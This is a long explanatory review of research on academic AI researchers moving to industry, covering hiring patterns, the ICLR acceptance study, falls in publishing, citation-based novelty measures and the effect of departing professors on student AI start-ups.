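The firms also seem to want the same people that universities used to want. For each AI paper that a doctoral student published before graduating, the chance of a first job at one of the six firms was 0.7 percentage points higher, about 9% above the average. Students with more AI papers had a slightly lower chance of a tenure-track job, while those with more papers in other areas of computer science had a higher one. *Reveal or Conceal?*, an earlier study by Wu of more than 40,000 people with computer science doctorates, found that those who published at a conference were twice as likely to move to a top firm the next year as similar colleagues who had not.

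### A test at an AI conference

These patterns could arise even if companies ignored papers. Students who want to work at Google may choose to write AI papers, or the most able students may both publish more and get better offers. To separate these possibilities, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences. Since 2017 it has made public every submission, including rejected ones, along with the referees' reports and scores.

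Three or four referees score each paper from 1 to 10, where 6 means "marginally accept", and an editor makes the decision. Editors accepted more than 80% of papers with an average score above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. In between, the decision depended a good deal on which editor a paper got. NeurIPS, another leading conference, tested this in 2014 by having a second group of editors review some of the papers. The second group rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. Luck therefore decides many cases near the line, so the decisions are close to a natural experiment, in which chance sorts similar people into different groups.

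The accepted and rejected authors as a whole were not similar, however. Miserocchi and colleagues started from about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. A paper's most common score averaged 6.3 among accepted authors and 4.0 among rejected ones, so a plain comparison of the two groups would mostly reflect the difference between good papers and weak ones.

They dealt with this by giving more weight to the rejected authors who looked most like accepted ones. For each author they estimated the probability p of acceptance from the paper's scores and the author's age, sex, education, past jobs and earlier publications. Each accepted author counts as one person, and each rejected author as p ÷ (1 − p) people. A rejected author with a 75% chance of acceptance therefore counts as three people, and one with a 10% chance as a ninth of a person. They chose the probabilities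 so that the weighted averages of the two groups matched exactly on all these characteristics. Among people outside the six firms, the weighted groups were also equally likely to have worked at one of those firms in the three years before the conference.

An accepted paper raised an author's chance of working at one of the six firms by 2.9 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points after two to three years. The later rise is large for a single paper, since only 11% of all 2020 doctoral graduates were at one of these firms three years after finishing.

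The effect was strongest for students and postdocs, reaching 9.4 points in the third year. It was about 2 points for people with an established university job. Companies evidently used the papers mainly to find researchers before a university had hired them.

The weighting wasn't perfect. The average score, which Miserocchi and colleagues left out of the weights, was 6.5 for accepted papers and 6.2 for the weighted rejected ones. If accepted papers were a little better, some of the effect may come from ability that companies would have noticed anyway. The researchers also checked whether people with an accepted paper were simply more likely to update their profiles, and found that they were no more likely to report a full-time job.

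It is also hard to separate the effect of the paper from the effect of going to the conference. Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gets them a booth and a chance to meet authors. Students and postdocs with an accepted paper were about 1 percentage point more likely to join one of the smaller sponsors within a year. They were no more likely to join companies that sponsored the conference only in the previous or following year, so meeting recruiters seems to matter. The same test can't be run for the six big firms because they sponsor almost every year.

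### Men and women

Having a paper accepted affected men's and women's careers differently. Among the 2,354 male students and postdocs, it raised the chance of a job at one of the six firms by 9.4 percentage points after three years but did not improve the chance of a tenure-track job. Among the 728 women, it raised the chance of a job at one of these firms by 2.8 points in the year of the conference, but the gain didn't last. Their chance of a tenure-track job rose by 4 points that year and by 7 points one to two years later.

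Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities may have been trying to hire more women. Preferences could also differ, and there are so few women that the estimates vary a lot from year to year. Still, the result fits the payroll data, in which women's share of AI researchers grew much faster in universities than in industry. The difference may matter for pay. Akcigit and colleagues found that from 2011 to 2021, women in AI earned 72% as much as men in industry and 83% as much in universities, though both men and women earned more in industry.

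An accepted paper made men more likely to join a big firm, but some of them might otherwise have joined a smaller company, so the experiment doesn't show that universities lost any men. The 2-point effect among established academics is more direct evidence of poaching.

### The missing papers

Miserocchi and colleagues then compared the publication records of people whose first recorded move was to one of the six firms with those of people whose first was to a tenure-track job, over the five years before and after the move. Those who went to the firms had published an average of 0.495 conference papers a year just before moving. Five years later they were publishing 57% fewer than they would have if they had followed the tenure-track group's path, or about one paper fewer every three and a half years. AI papers fell by 46%, and papers in other areas of computer science by 65%.

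An estimated 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers are missing from the public record each year because researchers chose the big firms over universities. That is roughly 10,700 researchers each publishing about 0.1 fewer AI papers and 0.18 fewer papers in other areas a year.

They give two reasons why the estimate may be wrong, one making it too high and the other too low. Researchers may work harder than usual on papers when they hope a top firm will hire them. Their output would then be unusually high just before the move, and the estimate would exaggerate the fall. But these researchers' output had also been growing faster than that of the tenure-track group. If it would have kept growing faster without the move, the estimate understates the fall.

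Both problems affect AI papers more than papers in other areas of computer science. The two groups' output in those other areas followed broadly parallel trends before the move, so the figure of 1,978 is more reliable than the figure of 1,050.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes each of these people would otherwise have had a tenure-track career. Universities have a limited number of these posts, and only 15% of recent doctorates held one. Without the big firms, many of the 10,700 would probably have joined smaller companies, where people also publish less than professors do. Others would have taken posts whose current holders also publish. Universities would therefore probably have produced fewer than 3,000 additional papers a year, though nobody has estimated how many fewer.

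The papers that go unwritten when researchers move to companies may not be the most important ones. After people moved to the six firms, their chance of publishing anything that other researchers cited within three years fell by about 11 percentage points from a base of 26%. But they became slightly more likely than the tenure-track group to write an AI paper among the most-cited tenth, and slightly less likely to write an equally highly cited paper in other areas. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers' work became less novel and had less impact after such moves.

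Outside AI, publishing fell most in databases, human-computer interaction, security and robotics. Miserocchi and colleagues worry particularly about security and robotics, because fewer researchers outside the companies will be checking whether robots and systems that handle personal data are safe. Within AI, publishing fell least in language processing, perhaps because the big firms had the compute for work that universities couldn't do.

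### Comparing the two studies

Both groups found that publishing fell by around 60%, but they were not measuring the same thing.

| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of job histories | American payroll records | Profiles that people write themselves, worldwide |
| Papers counted | Papers of every kind | Papers at 89 computer science conferences |
| Movers | Anyone who left a university for a job outside higher education and stayed out for four years | Anyone whose first recorded move was to one of six firms |
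| Comparison group | People who moved between universities | People who took a tenure-track job |
| Movers' papers per year before the move | 2.09 | 0.495 |
| Fall in papers | 65% after three years | 57% after five years |

Payroll records include pay and are more reliable than profiles, which people can embellish or leave out of date. But they cover only the United States and don't show what a person's job involves. The profiles give job titles, so only Miserocchi and colleagues could distinguish tenure-track posts from other university jobs.

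The groups also reached opposite conclusions about which researchers leave. In the payroll data, people who went to industry had been publishing 2.09 papers a year, while people who moved between universities had been publishing 3.39. In the profile data, people who went to the six big firms had been publishing more than people who took tenure-track jobs, and nearly twice as much in the main areas of AI. Both findings can be true, because the six firms probably picked the most productive young AI researchers, while industry as a whole also took many people whose academic careers were going less well.

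Moving to industry probably reduces the average leaver's output of papers by less than the 57–65% found in the two studies, although selection is unlikely to explain all of a fall this large. Difference-in-differences can't remove a change that happens at the same time as the move. A postdoc who gives up on becoming a professor may lose interest in writing papers and take a company job in the same year, and would have published less wherever they went. Both studies also compare leavers with people who got a new university job, and those on the tenure track must publish to keep it.

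Akcigit and colleagues left out the year before the move, when researchers may already be changing how much they publish in anticipation, whereas Miserocchi and colleagues measured the fall from that year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher normally publishes 0.4 papers a year, raises this to 0.5 in the year before joining a company, and publishes 0.2 a year afterwards. The fall is 60% measured from the year before the move and 50% measured from the normal level.

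Neither group could see research that companies keep to themselves. A researcher who stops publishing may be doing as much research as before, or may have become a manager. Either way, open science loses their contributions, but the loss to knowledge as a whole is smaller if they are still doing research.

### What has changed since

The payroll data end in 2021 and the career profiles in 2023. The publication estimates cover moves only up to 2018, because Akcigit and colleagues needed three years of data after each move and Miserocchi and colleagues needed five. Neither estimate covers anyone who joined a company after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

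The list of six firms is also out of date. It omits OpenAI and Anthropic, so a student who went to either would count as having gone to an ordinary company. The data can show placement three years after graduation only for students who graduated in 2020 or earlier, so there is no comparable figure for those who graduated during the recent rise in pay.

It is hard to say how newer data would change the results. Higher pay has probably raised exit rates above 3.4%. If companies have become more secretive as competition has grown, publishing may fall by more than 65% after a move. But some recent moves may be shorter. According to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, the economist Chad Jones and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman are among four academics who joined AI companies on leave from their universities. Payroll records would show an American professor on leave as having left if the company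 paid most of the professor's income. The publication comparison would leave out a professor who returned within four years.

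## Publication studies: the kind of research done in universities and companies

The two career-record studies found that researchers publish 57% and 65% fewer papers after joining a company, but those figures count every paper equally. A move might also change what researchers work on. The loss is larger than the count suggests if a researcher drops an unusual line of work to improve a product, and may be smaller if they get the compute for an experiment that no university could afford. Several groups have tried to measure changes in the kind of research people do from what papers cite, who cites them and what they are about, mostly with data that end in 2020 or 2021.

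### Measuring novelty from citations

A widely used measure of novelty assumes that original papers combine sources that people rarely combine. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, applied it to papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. For each paper, the method lists every pair of journals or conferences in the references, so a paper that cites five of them has ten pairs. It then compares how often each pair occurs in the literature with how often it occurs after a computer has shuffled the citations at random:

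z = (actual count − average shuffled count) ÷ standard deviation of the shuffled counts

If two leading AI conferences appear together 5,000 times, and shuffling gives an average of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, their z is +40 and the pair is very conventional. If an AI conference and a cancer journal appear together 10 times, and shuffling gives an average of 40 with a standard deviation of 10, their z is −3 and the pair is unusual. A paper's median z measures how conventional it is, and its novelty depends on the most unusual tenth of its pairs.

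The other common measure, the CD index, is based on whether later papers that cite a paper also cite its references. If they don't, the paper seems to have replaced the work it built on, and researchers call it disruptive. In the simplest version, if 100 later papers cite it and 30 of them also cite its references, the score is (70 − 30) ÷ 100 = 0.4. Scores run from −1 to 1.

Neither measure captures everything people mean by originality. A paper can score as novel because it applies a known method to a new subject, and a paper with a radical idea can score as conventional because its reference list is ordinary. Liang and colleagues' examples of very novel work include a paper that applied Bayesian statistics and neural networks to chest X-rays. Their examples of very influential work include the paper on Adam, now one of the most common methods for training neural networks.

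### Papers after the move

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. According to the literature survey *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), that study covered 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021 and found that their papers became less cited, less disruptive and less novel the longer they worked in industry.

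*Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a finding that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the next year as researchers ten years into their careers with average citations. The ratio is so large partly because the two groups differ in both career stage and citations. If being early in a career and being highly cited each made a move ten times as likely, together they would make it 100 times as likely, but most pairs of researchers would differ far less. In the American payroll data, people under 40 left universities about six times as often as older colleagues.

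The fall in impact is harder to interpret, partly because companies tend to hire people whose recent papers have done unusually well, and some of that success is luck. Their next papers would probably have attracted fewer citations even if they had stayed. Disruptiveness has also been falling across science. One study in the same survey found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% by 2020. A fair test has to compare movers with researchers who had equally good records but stayed at universities over the same years.

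Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six big technology firms became slightly more likely than the tenure-track group to write a very highly cited AI paper. Both this finding and the result it seems to contradict can be true. The table shows how, using ten imaginary researchers in one year at a university and in one year after they have all moved to companies. At the university, one paper gets 100 citations and nine get 20 each. At the companies, two papers get 100 citations each, two get 5 each, and six researchers publish nothing.

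| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10 | 4 |
| Papers with 100 citations | 1 | 2 |
| Citations per researcher | 28 | 21 |
| Citations per paper | 28 | 52.5 |

The move from universities to companies has doubled the number of very successful papers and nearly doubled the citations per paper, but each researcher's total impact has fallen by a quarter. Whether a study finds that impact rose or fell therefore depends on which measure it uses.

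The studies also use different comparison groups. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people at six very rich firms with people who had just started tenure-track jobs, whereas the other study covers moves into industry generally. Whether the research is about AI probably matters most. Miserocchi and colleagues' movers became slightly less likely to write a highly cited paper outside AI, where a big company's compute is less of an advantage. Most likely, moving to a rich company helps some people write a few important AI papers, while the typical mover's published work has less influence.

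### Life scientists who went into business

Research on the life sciences is older, and its findings are no more consistent. In *Commercializing Science*, Toole and Czarnitzki (2010) used records of a federal grant programme for small businesses to follow American life scientists who started or joined companies. They compared these scientists with randomly chosen peers and concluded that the loss to university research was not trivial.

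Blomfield (2022) studied regenerative medicine, which tries to repair or replace damaged tissue, and found that scientists who moved to industry later published more conceptually diverse work. Blomfield distinguishes knowledge of a topic from general research skill. A company that wants general research skill can put a scientist to work on several topics, whereas academic scientists tend to specialise narrowly.

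*Attention to Exploration* also found a benefit, among all researchers at Imperial College London between 2001 and 2012. Academics who founded companies shifted to new topics and produced work with more impact. But many academic founders keep their university posts, so the result is better evidence about part-time commercial work than about leaving the university entirely.

A scientist's work can also become more varied while the field becomes narrower. If a hundred specialists, each in a different subject, move to companies and all switch to the same three subjects, the field shrinks from a hundred subjects to three even though each scientist works on more subjects than before.

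### University teams and company teams

Liang and colleagues compared teams instead of following individual researchers. They sorted papers by whether the authors all worked at universities, all worked at companies, or came from both. Among papers published in 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely than those by university teams to be in the most-cited 10% after five years. University teams scored higher on novelty, and their median score in 2020 was 2.8 times that of company teams.

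The table gives the differences after adjusting for team size, the authors' seniority and past citations, and the branch of AI, since company teams might be larger, more senior or in more popular subjects. Zero is roughly the average, and higher values mean more citations or more novelty.

| Team | Citations | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| University only | −0.17 | 9.5 |
| Company only | 0.01 | −11.5 |
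| Mixed | 0.16 | 2.0 |

Papers by company teams got roughly 20% more citations in their first three years than papers by university teams (a gap of 0.18 in log citations). Before adjusting for team size and seniority, the gap was about 30%, so those factors explain some of it but not most.

Papers by mixed teams got the most citations, but their novelty depended on who led the team. In AI, the first and last authors usually direct the work. When both were academics, the paper resembled a university paper, with more novelty and fewer citations, and when both worked at companies, it resembled a company paper. This fits the model by Aghion and colleagues, in which the sectors differ mainly in who decides what to work on.

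Universities can produce more highly cited papers than companies, even if each company paper is more likely to be highly cited, because universities publish many more papers. For example, if 8% of 1,000 university papers are highly cited, universities have 80. If company papers are 74% more likely to be highly cited, about 14% of them are, so 200 company papers include 28. *The New Gravity* reports that academia was still the leading institutional source of highly cited AI research in 2025.

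In most sciences, novel papers eventually attract more citations than conventional ones, but in AI the novel university papers never caught up. Liang and colleagues suggest that the field may move so fast that a paper that isn't noticed quickly is soon out of date. The novelty measure may also give high scores to unusual reference lists that nobody finds useful. The study can't settle this, and it doesn't account for researchers moving from universities to companies. Most company researchers trained at universities, so some of what looks like company research may be the product of university training.

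### Which topics each sector studies

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied the subject matter of papers posted to a large public archive up to August 2020. They used software to group the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across the topics and how different the topics were from one another.

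The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012, as researchers tried neural networks on many new problems, then levelled off from about 2017. The timing of the plateau varied by measure, but the result held with different software and a different definition of an AI paper.

Papers with a company author covered a narrower range than other papers. To compare the two groups fairly, Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 papers from each. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising, and hardware for training neural networks. Universities did relatively more on medical scans, health care, epidemics, law and ethics, and on methods other than neural networks. But universities were also relatively strong on self-driving vehicles, and companies on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed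 to fool a model.

The gap is less certain when individual organisations are compared. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations that had each published at least 75 AI papers, adjusting for the number of papers each had published. Companies' research was narrower in 15 of 18 versions of the calculation, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford. These universities work closely with companies, and 60% of company papers had at least one university co-author.

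Losing a Stanford professor to Google may change the range of topics in AI research less than losing one from a smaller university that works on unfashionable topics. Companies seem to recruit mostly from universities like Stanford.

Companies can also influence what university researchers choose to study. Company papers received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for other papers, and still received about twice as many after Klinger and colleagues allowed for topic and year. *The field factor*, the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore's summary of a study of many sciences, says that heavy publishing by companies may draw academics towards subjects that matter to industry. It also says that top universities seem better at balancing academic and industry interests, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow range of AI research at leading American universities.

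Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive. Variety isn't always valuable, and they point out that some of it may come from academics who lack the equipment or skills to use better methods. They argue for preserving variety because the main mathematical method for training neural networks had little practical use for decades, and AI would have been much worse off if everyone had dropped it.

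### Who builds the large models

University and company research differ most in the development of large models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, when the average industry model was 29 times the size of the average academic one. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one company author grew much more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

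*Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence* reports that in 2011 about 41% of new AI PhD graduates in the United States took jobs in industry and 42% in academia. By 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% into academia.

Newer counts use a list of "notable" models, chosen mainly for their performance, influence or wide use. In 2023, industry produced 51 of them, universities produced 15, and the two produced 21 jointly. In 2024, industry produced 55 and universities alone produced none. Industry's share was close to 90% in 2024 and above 90% by 2025.

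These figures reflect who can afford to build the best-known models, but they are a poor guide to who came up with the ideas in them. A professor who stays at a university can still study models that companies release, but only a few people outside companies can now train one of comparable size. Staying at a university has become much less attractive for researchers whose questions can only be answered by training large models, and a university that loses such researchers can't easily replace their work by hiring someone else.

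### Whether the two sectors complement each other

Many people see the split between university and company research as a sensible division of labour. Universities explore ideas that have no obvious use, and companies have the money, data and engineers to develop the promising ones. *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions* (Bikard, Teodoridis and Vakili, 2018) argues that, in general, each side can concentrate on what it does best, and that working together moves knowledge quickly between them. In AI, university researchers developed the training method for neural networks and ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the 2012 competition. Google then developed the transformer, and Microsoft developed a very deep image network. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* says that many of the ideas behind companies' advances came from universities and public laboratories.

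Publication studies find that university teams produce more unusual work and company teams more influential work, even when the teams are similar in size and seniority. Joint papers don't combine the two advantages, because they resemble the work of whichever side leads them. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, found something similar in about 9,250 AI papers linked to published code. University-only teams still wrote most of the papers, while mixed teams worked more like company teams and did better with both their papers and their code. A university that responds to company hiring by doing more joint projects may therefore gain influence but lose some of its distinctive research.

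The argument is also weaker because leading universities resemble companies. If Stanford and Google study similar things, they are closer to being substitutes, and a researcher's work changes less when they move from one to the other. Less famous universities may complement companies better.

The complementarity of university and company research is a reason to worry about brain drain, though people sometimes cite it as a reason not to. If both sectors did the same research, a researcher who moved would carry on the same work elsewhere. The more their research differs, the more universities lose work that companies won't replace. Complementarity is a reason to want both sectors well staffed, but it doesn't determine the right balance between them.

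### Companies are publishing less of their best work

The loss from each move also depends on how much companies publish. Large American companies in many industries have cut back on publishing science, but AI was an exception, with industry authors on about a quarter of papers, according to *The field factor*. Klinger and colleagues give three reasons AI companies were so open: publishing attracted researchers, a method was worth more to a company with its own data and computers, and the big firms operated in neighbouring markets and didn't compete directly.

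Companies have had more commercial reason to withhold research since ChatGPT's release in 2022, because Google, Meta, OpenAI and others have been selling or giving away rival products built on the same methods. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. These policy changes don't show how many papers would otherwise have appeared.

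Research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that don't, according to Schneier and Sanders. A company that pays $500,000 for a job with no publishing could in principle fill it for $400,000 by allowing papers. For firms competing over products worth billions, $100,000 per researcher is a small price for keeping a method secret.

By the payroll estimates, 100 people who leave universities publish 74 papers a year instead of 209, a loss of 135. If their employers then halved the number of papers they release, the 100 would publish 37, and the loss would rise by about a quarter, to 172. Even if employers released nothing, the loss would rise only to 209, about 55% more than now, because most of the papers are already lost.

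The effect on important papers could be much larger. The evidence that movers write slightly more of the most-cited AI papers comes from moves up to 2018, a period when Google published the transformer and BERT, an influential language model. Companies would now be most likely to hold back results like these. If they held back their best work but kept publishing routine papers, the number of papers would hardly change, but the public would lose most of the benefit it used to get when researchers moved to companies.

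## What happens to students when AI professors leave

A professor who joins a company publishes fewer papers and trains fewer students, or none. Publication counts don't measure the loss of training. Gofman and Jin (2022) came closest to measuring it in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, which counted 211 departing AI professors and studied students who founded AI start-ups. They found that universities that lost AI professors later produced fewer AI founders, and that those founders' companies raised less money. The 2022 manuscript gives the numbers and tests in detail, and the abstract of the version the Journal of Finance published in 2024 reports the same findings.

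### Counting departures and founders

Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn for AI professors, partly by using the names of 7,650 people who had reviewed papers or served on committees for three large AI conferences. This left them with 4,086 profiles of tenured or tenure-track professors. They counted a professor as departing on the date a new company job began, even if the professor kept a university post. Of the 211 professors who departed, 141 left their universities completely and 70 kept an affiliation. The number of departures per year rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018.

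More professors probably left than Gofman and Jin counted. Their sample included 71% of the AI faculty listed on the websites of four universities. If it also included 71% of the professors who left, about 300 left in total.

Each university's loss rate is the share of its AI professors who left in a year, averaged over three years. A university that loses one of its ten AI professors in three years has a rate of 3.3% a year.

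Gofman and Jin found the founders in Crunchbase, a database of start-ups that labels companies with keywords such as "machine learning" or "robotics". They identified 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded an AI company. For comparison, they identified 1,531 graduates of the same universities who had founded other information technology companies. About a quarter of the AI founders had a PhD, compared with 9% of the others.

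### Why the timing matters

If professors help future founders by teaching them, students who arrive after a professor has left should lose the most, since those who were nearly finished had already learned much of what the professor had to teach. Gofman and Jin therefore separated departures four to six years before a founder graduated from those one to three years before. They compared each university with its own average and with other universities in the same year, which is similar in principle to difference-in-differences.

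The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the departure rate of tenured professors. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant.

| | Left 4–6 years before graduation | Left 1–3 years before graduation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI founders | −5% | −2%* |
| Early funding of AI start-ups | −20% | −17% |
| Number of other IT founders | −4%* | 0%* |
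| Early funding of other IT start-ups | 0%* | +14%* |

The 20% fall in early funding amounts to about $1.66 million for the average AI start-up. Departures of untenured professors had no clear effect on founders or funding. These professors were less likely than tenured ones to be supervising doctoral students, and some may have left because they were denied tenure.

The timing only roughly fits the teaching explanation. A master's course takes a year or two, so a student who graduated in 2016 would have missed a professor who left in either 2011 or 2013. For doctoral students, a departure four to six years before graduation usually comes near the start of the degree rather than before it.

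Gofman and Jin attribute the 17% fall in funding after the later departures to the effect on master's students. When they left out founders with master's degrees, the fall was no longer statistically significant. But the estimated fall was larger without those founders, and it lost significance because the sample shrank from 238 founders to 138. The later departures may therefore have hurt other founders too.

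### How large the effect is

A standard deviation is a small loss here, equal to 1.2% of a university's AI professors a year for three years, or about a quarter of one professor at an average university, which has seven. It is small because most universities lost no tenured AI professor in a given three-year period.

In another version of the calculation, Gofman and Jin compared universities that had lost at least one tenured AI professor four to six years earlier with those that had not. The universities that had lost professors had about 20% fewer founders, and the founders' funding was 47% lower. The funding figure is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with a fall of 15% to 67%.

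The 5% fall is in the number of founders plus one, because Gofman and Jin added one to every count before taking logarithms. They did this because many universities had no AI founders in a given year, and zero has no logarithm. For a university with ten founders a year, the fall is still about 5% of founders, but for a university with one, it is 9%. The average university had one AI founder every year and a half.

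The estimated drop in the number of founders after tenured professors left was concentrated in the ten highest-ranked computer science departments and was close to zero in other departments. The drop was largest when the departing professors worked on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and it was clear only for founders with master's degrees or doctorates. This pattern would be expected if the departures deprived students of advanced knowledge that they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

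### Other explanations

Gofman and Jin could not assign professors to leave at random, so they tested several other reasons why universities that lost professors might produce fewer founders.

Good applicants might avoid a university that has lost its best-known professors. To test this, Gofman and Jin counted 424 AI doctoral students who had won one of 11 prestigious fellowships within two years of starting their degrees. Universities did not enrol fewer of these students after losing AI professors. This is evidence against one way that hiring could weaken universities over time, since a department that still attracts excellent students has a good chance of recovering. But fellowship winners are a small elite, and most founders did not have doctorates. Some fellowships also came from companies that hire AI professors, such as Google and Facebook, and these companies may favour universities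 they already know.

**Lost contacts with investors.** A professor can introduce a student to investors, most likely ones nearby. Only 13% of the AI founders set up in the same city as their university, and Gofman and Jin report that departures affected founders who set up elsewhere more. For tenured professors who left four to six years earlier, though, the estimated effects on the two groups were similar in size. Because there were far fewer local founders, a fall of the same size is proportionally larger for them, so lost contacts may explain part of the effect. The comparison also can't measure the value of a famous supervisor's name, which might impress investors anywhere.

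Fewer students may found companies because departing professors hire them. Gofman and Jin argue against this explanation because such hiring should happen soon after a departure, when the professor still knows the students, but the effect on founders was strongest after four to six years. They also found that universities whose departing professors had raised more money for their own start-ups did not produce significantly fewer student founders. This comparison covers only the 62 professors who founded companies. For the 149 who took company jobs, Gofman and Jin rely on the argument that the most senior, such as Hinton and LeCun, could hire from the beginning.

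A university's general decline might cause it both to lose professors and to produce fewer AI founders. If so, it should also produce fewer founders of other IT companies. Funding for those companies did not fall after the earlier departures, which is good evidence that the loss was specific to AI. The evidence on the number of founders is weaker, because the estimated fall in other IT founders was 4%, nearly as large as the 5% for AI founders, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

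It is harder to rule out that companies recruited more graduates from universities where they had already hired a professor. Those graduates would have had less reason to start a company, even if their training was as good as ever. Gofman and Jin reply that recruiters would not need four to six years to discover a university, especially one in the top ten. This is a reasonable answer if recruiters are looking for new places to hire, but it is less convincing if a professor's move starts a relationship that grows over time. Babina and colleagues' study of company growth relied on the fact that such recruiting ties last for years.

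The loss of teaching is still the most plausible main cause, because it explains why the harm was specific to AI funding and strongest for advanced students and deep learning. The result also counts against the common view, argued by the economist Edward Lazear, that founders need a balance of skills and can hire specialists for the rest. Gofman and Jin suggest that AI founders need some specialist knowledge themselves, partly to judge which applicants understand the subject. Cohen and Levinthal similarly argued that companies need knowledge of their own to use outside research.

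### The 2019 draft

Most people who have heard of this research know an earlier, more dramatic version. In September 2019 Gofman and Jin released a draft that counted 221 departures, and Metz (2019) reported it in the New York Times the same day. Metz began by saying that the migration of professors had "hurt the post-college prospects of students" and gave the main result as a 13% fall in the number of AI founders.

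The draft measured only whether graduates founded companies and how much money they raised, not their prospects in general. Metz acknowledged further down that the researchers had not directly studied the quality of training. Joshua Graff Zivin, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, told him that students who don't start companies may still work in AI in other ways.

By 2022 the estimate for founders had fallen from 13% to nearly 5%. The sample had grown from 363 founders at 69 universities to 504 at 84, and from 177 start-ups to 432. The two percentages may also not be comparable. If the 13% was a percentage of founders rather than of founders plus one, the effect shrank by less than it seems. The funding estimates changed less. *Measurement in AI Policy* gives the 2019 results as a 22% fall in first-round funding and a 28% fall in the next main round, compared with 20%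 for all early funding in 2022.

The research reached policymakers before the estimate changed. *The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021) mentions reports by the US National Security Commission on AI, the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security. Stanford's AI Index (2021), a yearly collection of statistics about the field, also used the departure data. The counts of professors hardly changed between versions, so reports that used only those are still sound, but the 13% estimate has since been replaced.

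### Professors who half leave

The 70 professors who kept a university affiliation could go on teaching, but in the 2021 article Gofman reported that students' start-ups did worse after these partial departures than after complete ones. Gofman suggested that a professor with two jobs has less attention for students, and that the university can't hire a full-time replacement while the professor still holds the post.

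Gofman's third reason is that the most prominent professors are the most likely to keep a university affiliation. Losing most of a star's time may do more harm than losing all of a less distinguished colleague's, so the comparison doesn't show that the star's university would have been better off if the star had left completely. Testing that would require comparing equally prominent professors who did and didn't keep an affiliation.

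The finding is also weak evidence because Gofman's article gives no figures for it, and the 2022 manuscript counts full and partial departures together without comparing them. It is a reason to doubt that a joint appointment does students no harm, but it can't settle the dispute over whether universities should allow them.

Gofman also reported that when a professor left completely, students founded even fewer AI companies if the replacement was untenured or came from a lower-ranked institution. There was no measurable effect if the replacement had similar credentials.

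Head counts don't show this difference. An equally good replacement often comes from another university, which then has the same problem. The 2022 manuscript doesn't include the comparison of replacements or the partial-departure result.

### Professors dismissed in Nazi Germany

Companies choose which professors to hire, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing a professor from the effect of whatever made the company want them. The economist Fabian Waldinger studied professors who were dismissed for reasons unrelated to their research. In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish professors and political opponents. Some departments lost many of their best people, while others lost nobody. The University of Göttingen, then one of the world's leading centres of mathematics, lost more than half of its mathematics professors.

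Waldinger (2010) followed mathematics students who earned doctorates in Germany before and after the dismissals. Students in departments that lost eminent professors did much worse. Waldinger estimated that a one-standard-deviation fall in a department's faculty quality, measured by citations, reduced a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of eventually becoming a full professor by 10 points.

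Waldinger found in a 2012 paper that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained in departments that had lost distinguished scientists went on publishing about as much as those in departments that had lost nobody. Having an eminent colleague nearby seems to have mattered little to established researchers, whereas students depended on professors to learn how to do research.

Waldinger's study is better evidence about the training of researchers than the evidence from start-ups, because Waldinger measured whether students became successful researchers. It supports the seed-corn argument in one important respect, which is that losing a strong professor can permanently damage students' careers, even when the rest of the department carries on as before.

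It is unclear how large the damage would be in AI today. The dismissed professors were forced out of their posts, and many out of the country, while a professor who joins a company may still advise students or come back. Students can also now learn from online courses, published code and researchers elsewhere. But the finding about colleagues may understate the harm in AI, where a research group often shares software and machines that only a few people understand, as the researchers who stayed at MIT's AI Laboratory discovered in the early 1980s.

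### What start-ups reveal about training

Start-ups are an indirect measure of research training, though they are easy to count because databases record who founded them and how much money they raised. About 130 of the founders in Gofman and Jin's data had doctorates, spread over nine years and 84 universities. American universities now award far more computing doctorates than that every year. Most people with doctorates never start a company, and the founder data don't measure whether people with doctorates became better or worse researchers.

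A third of the founders had a master's degree as their highest qualification. Master's students learn mostly from courses rather than from years of work with a supervisor, so part of the effect probably comes from losing advanced teaching. That loss also matters, but a university can replace a good course more easily than a good supervisor.

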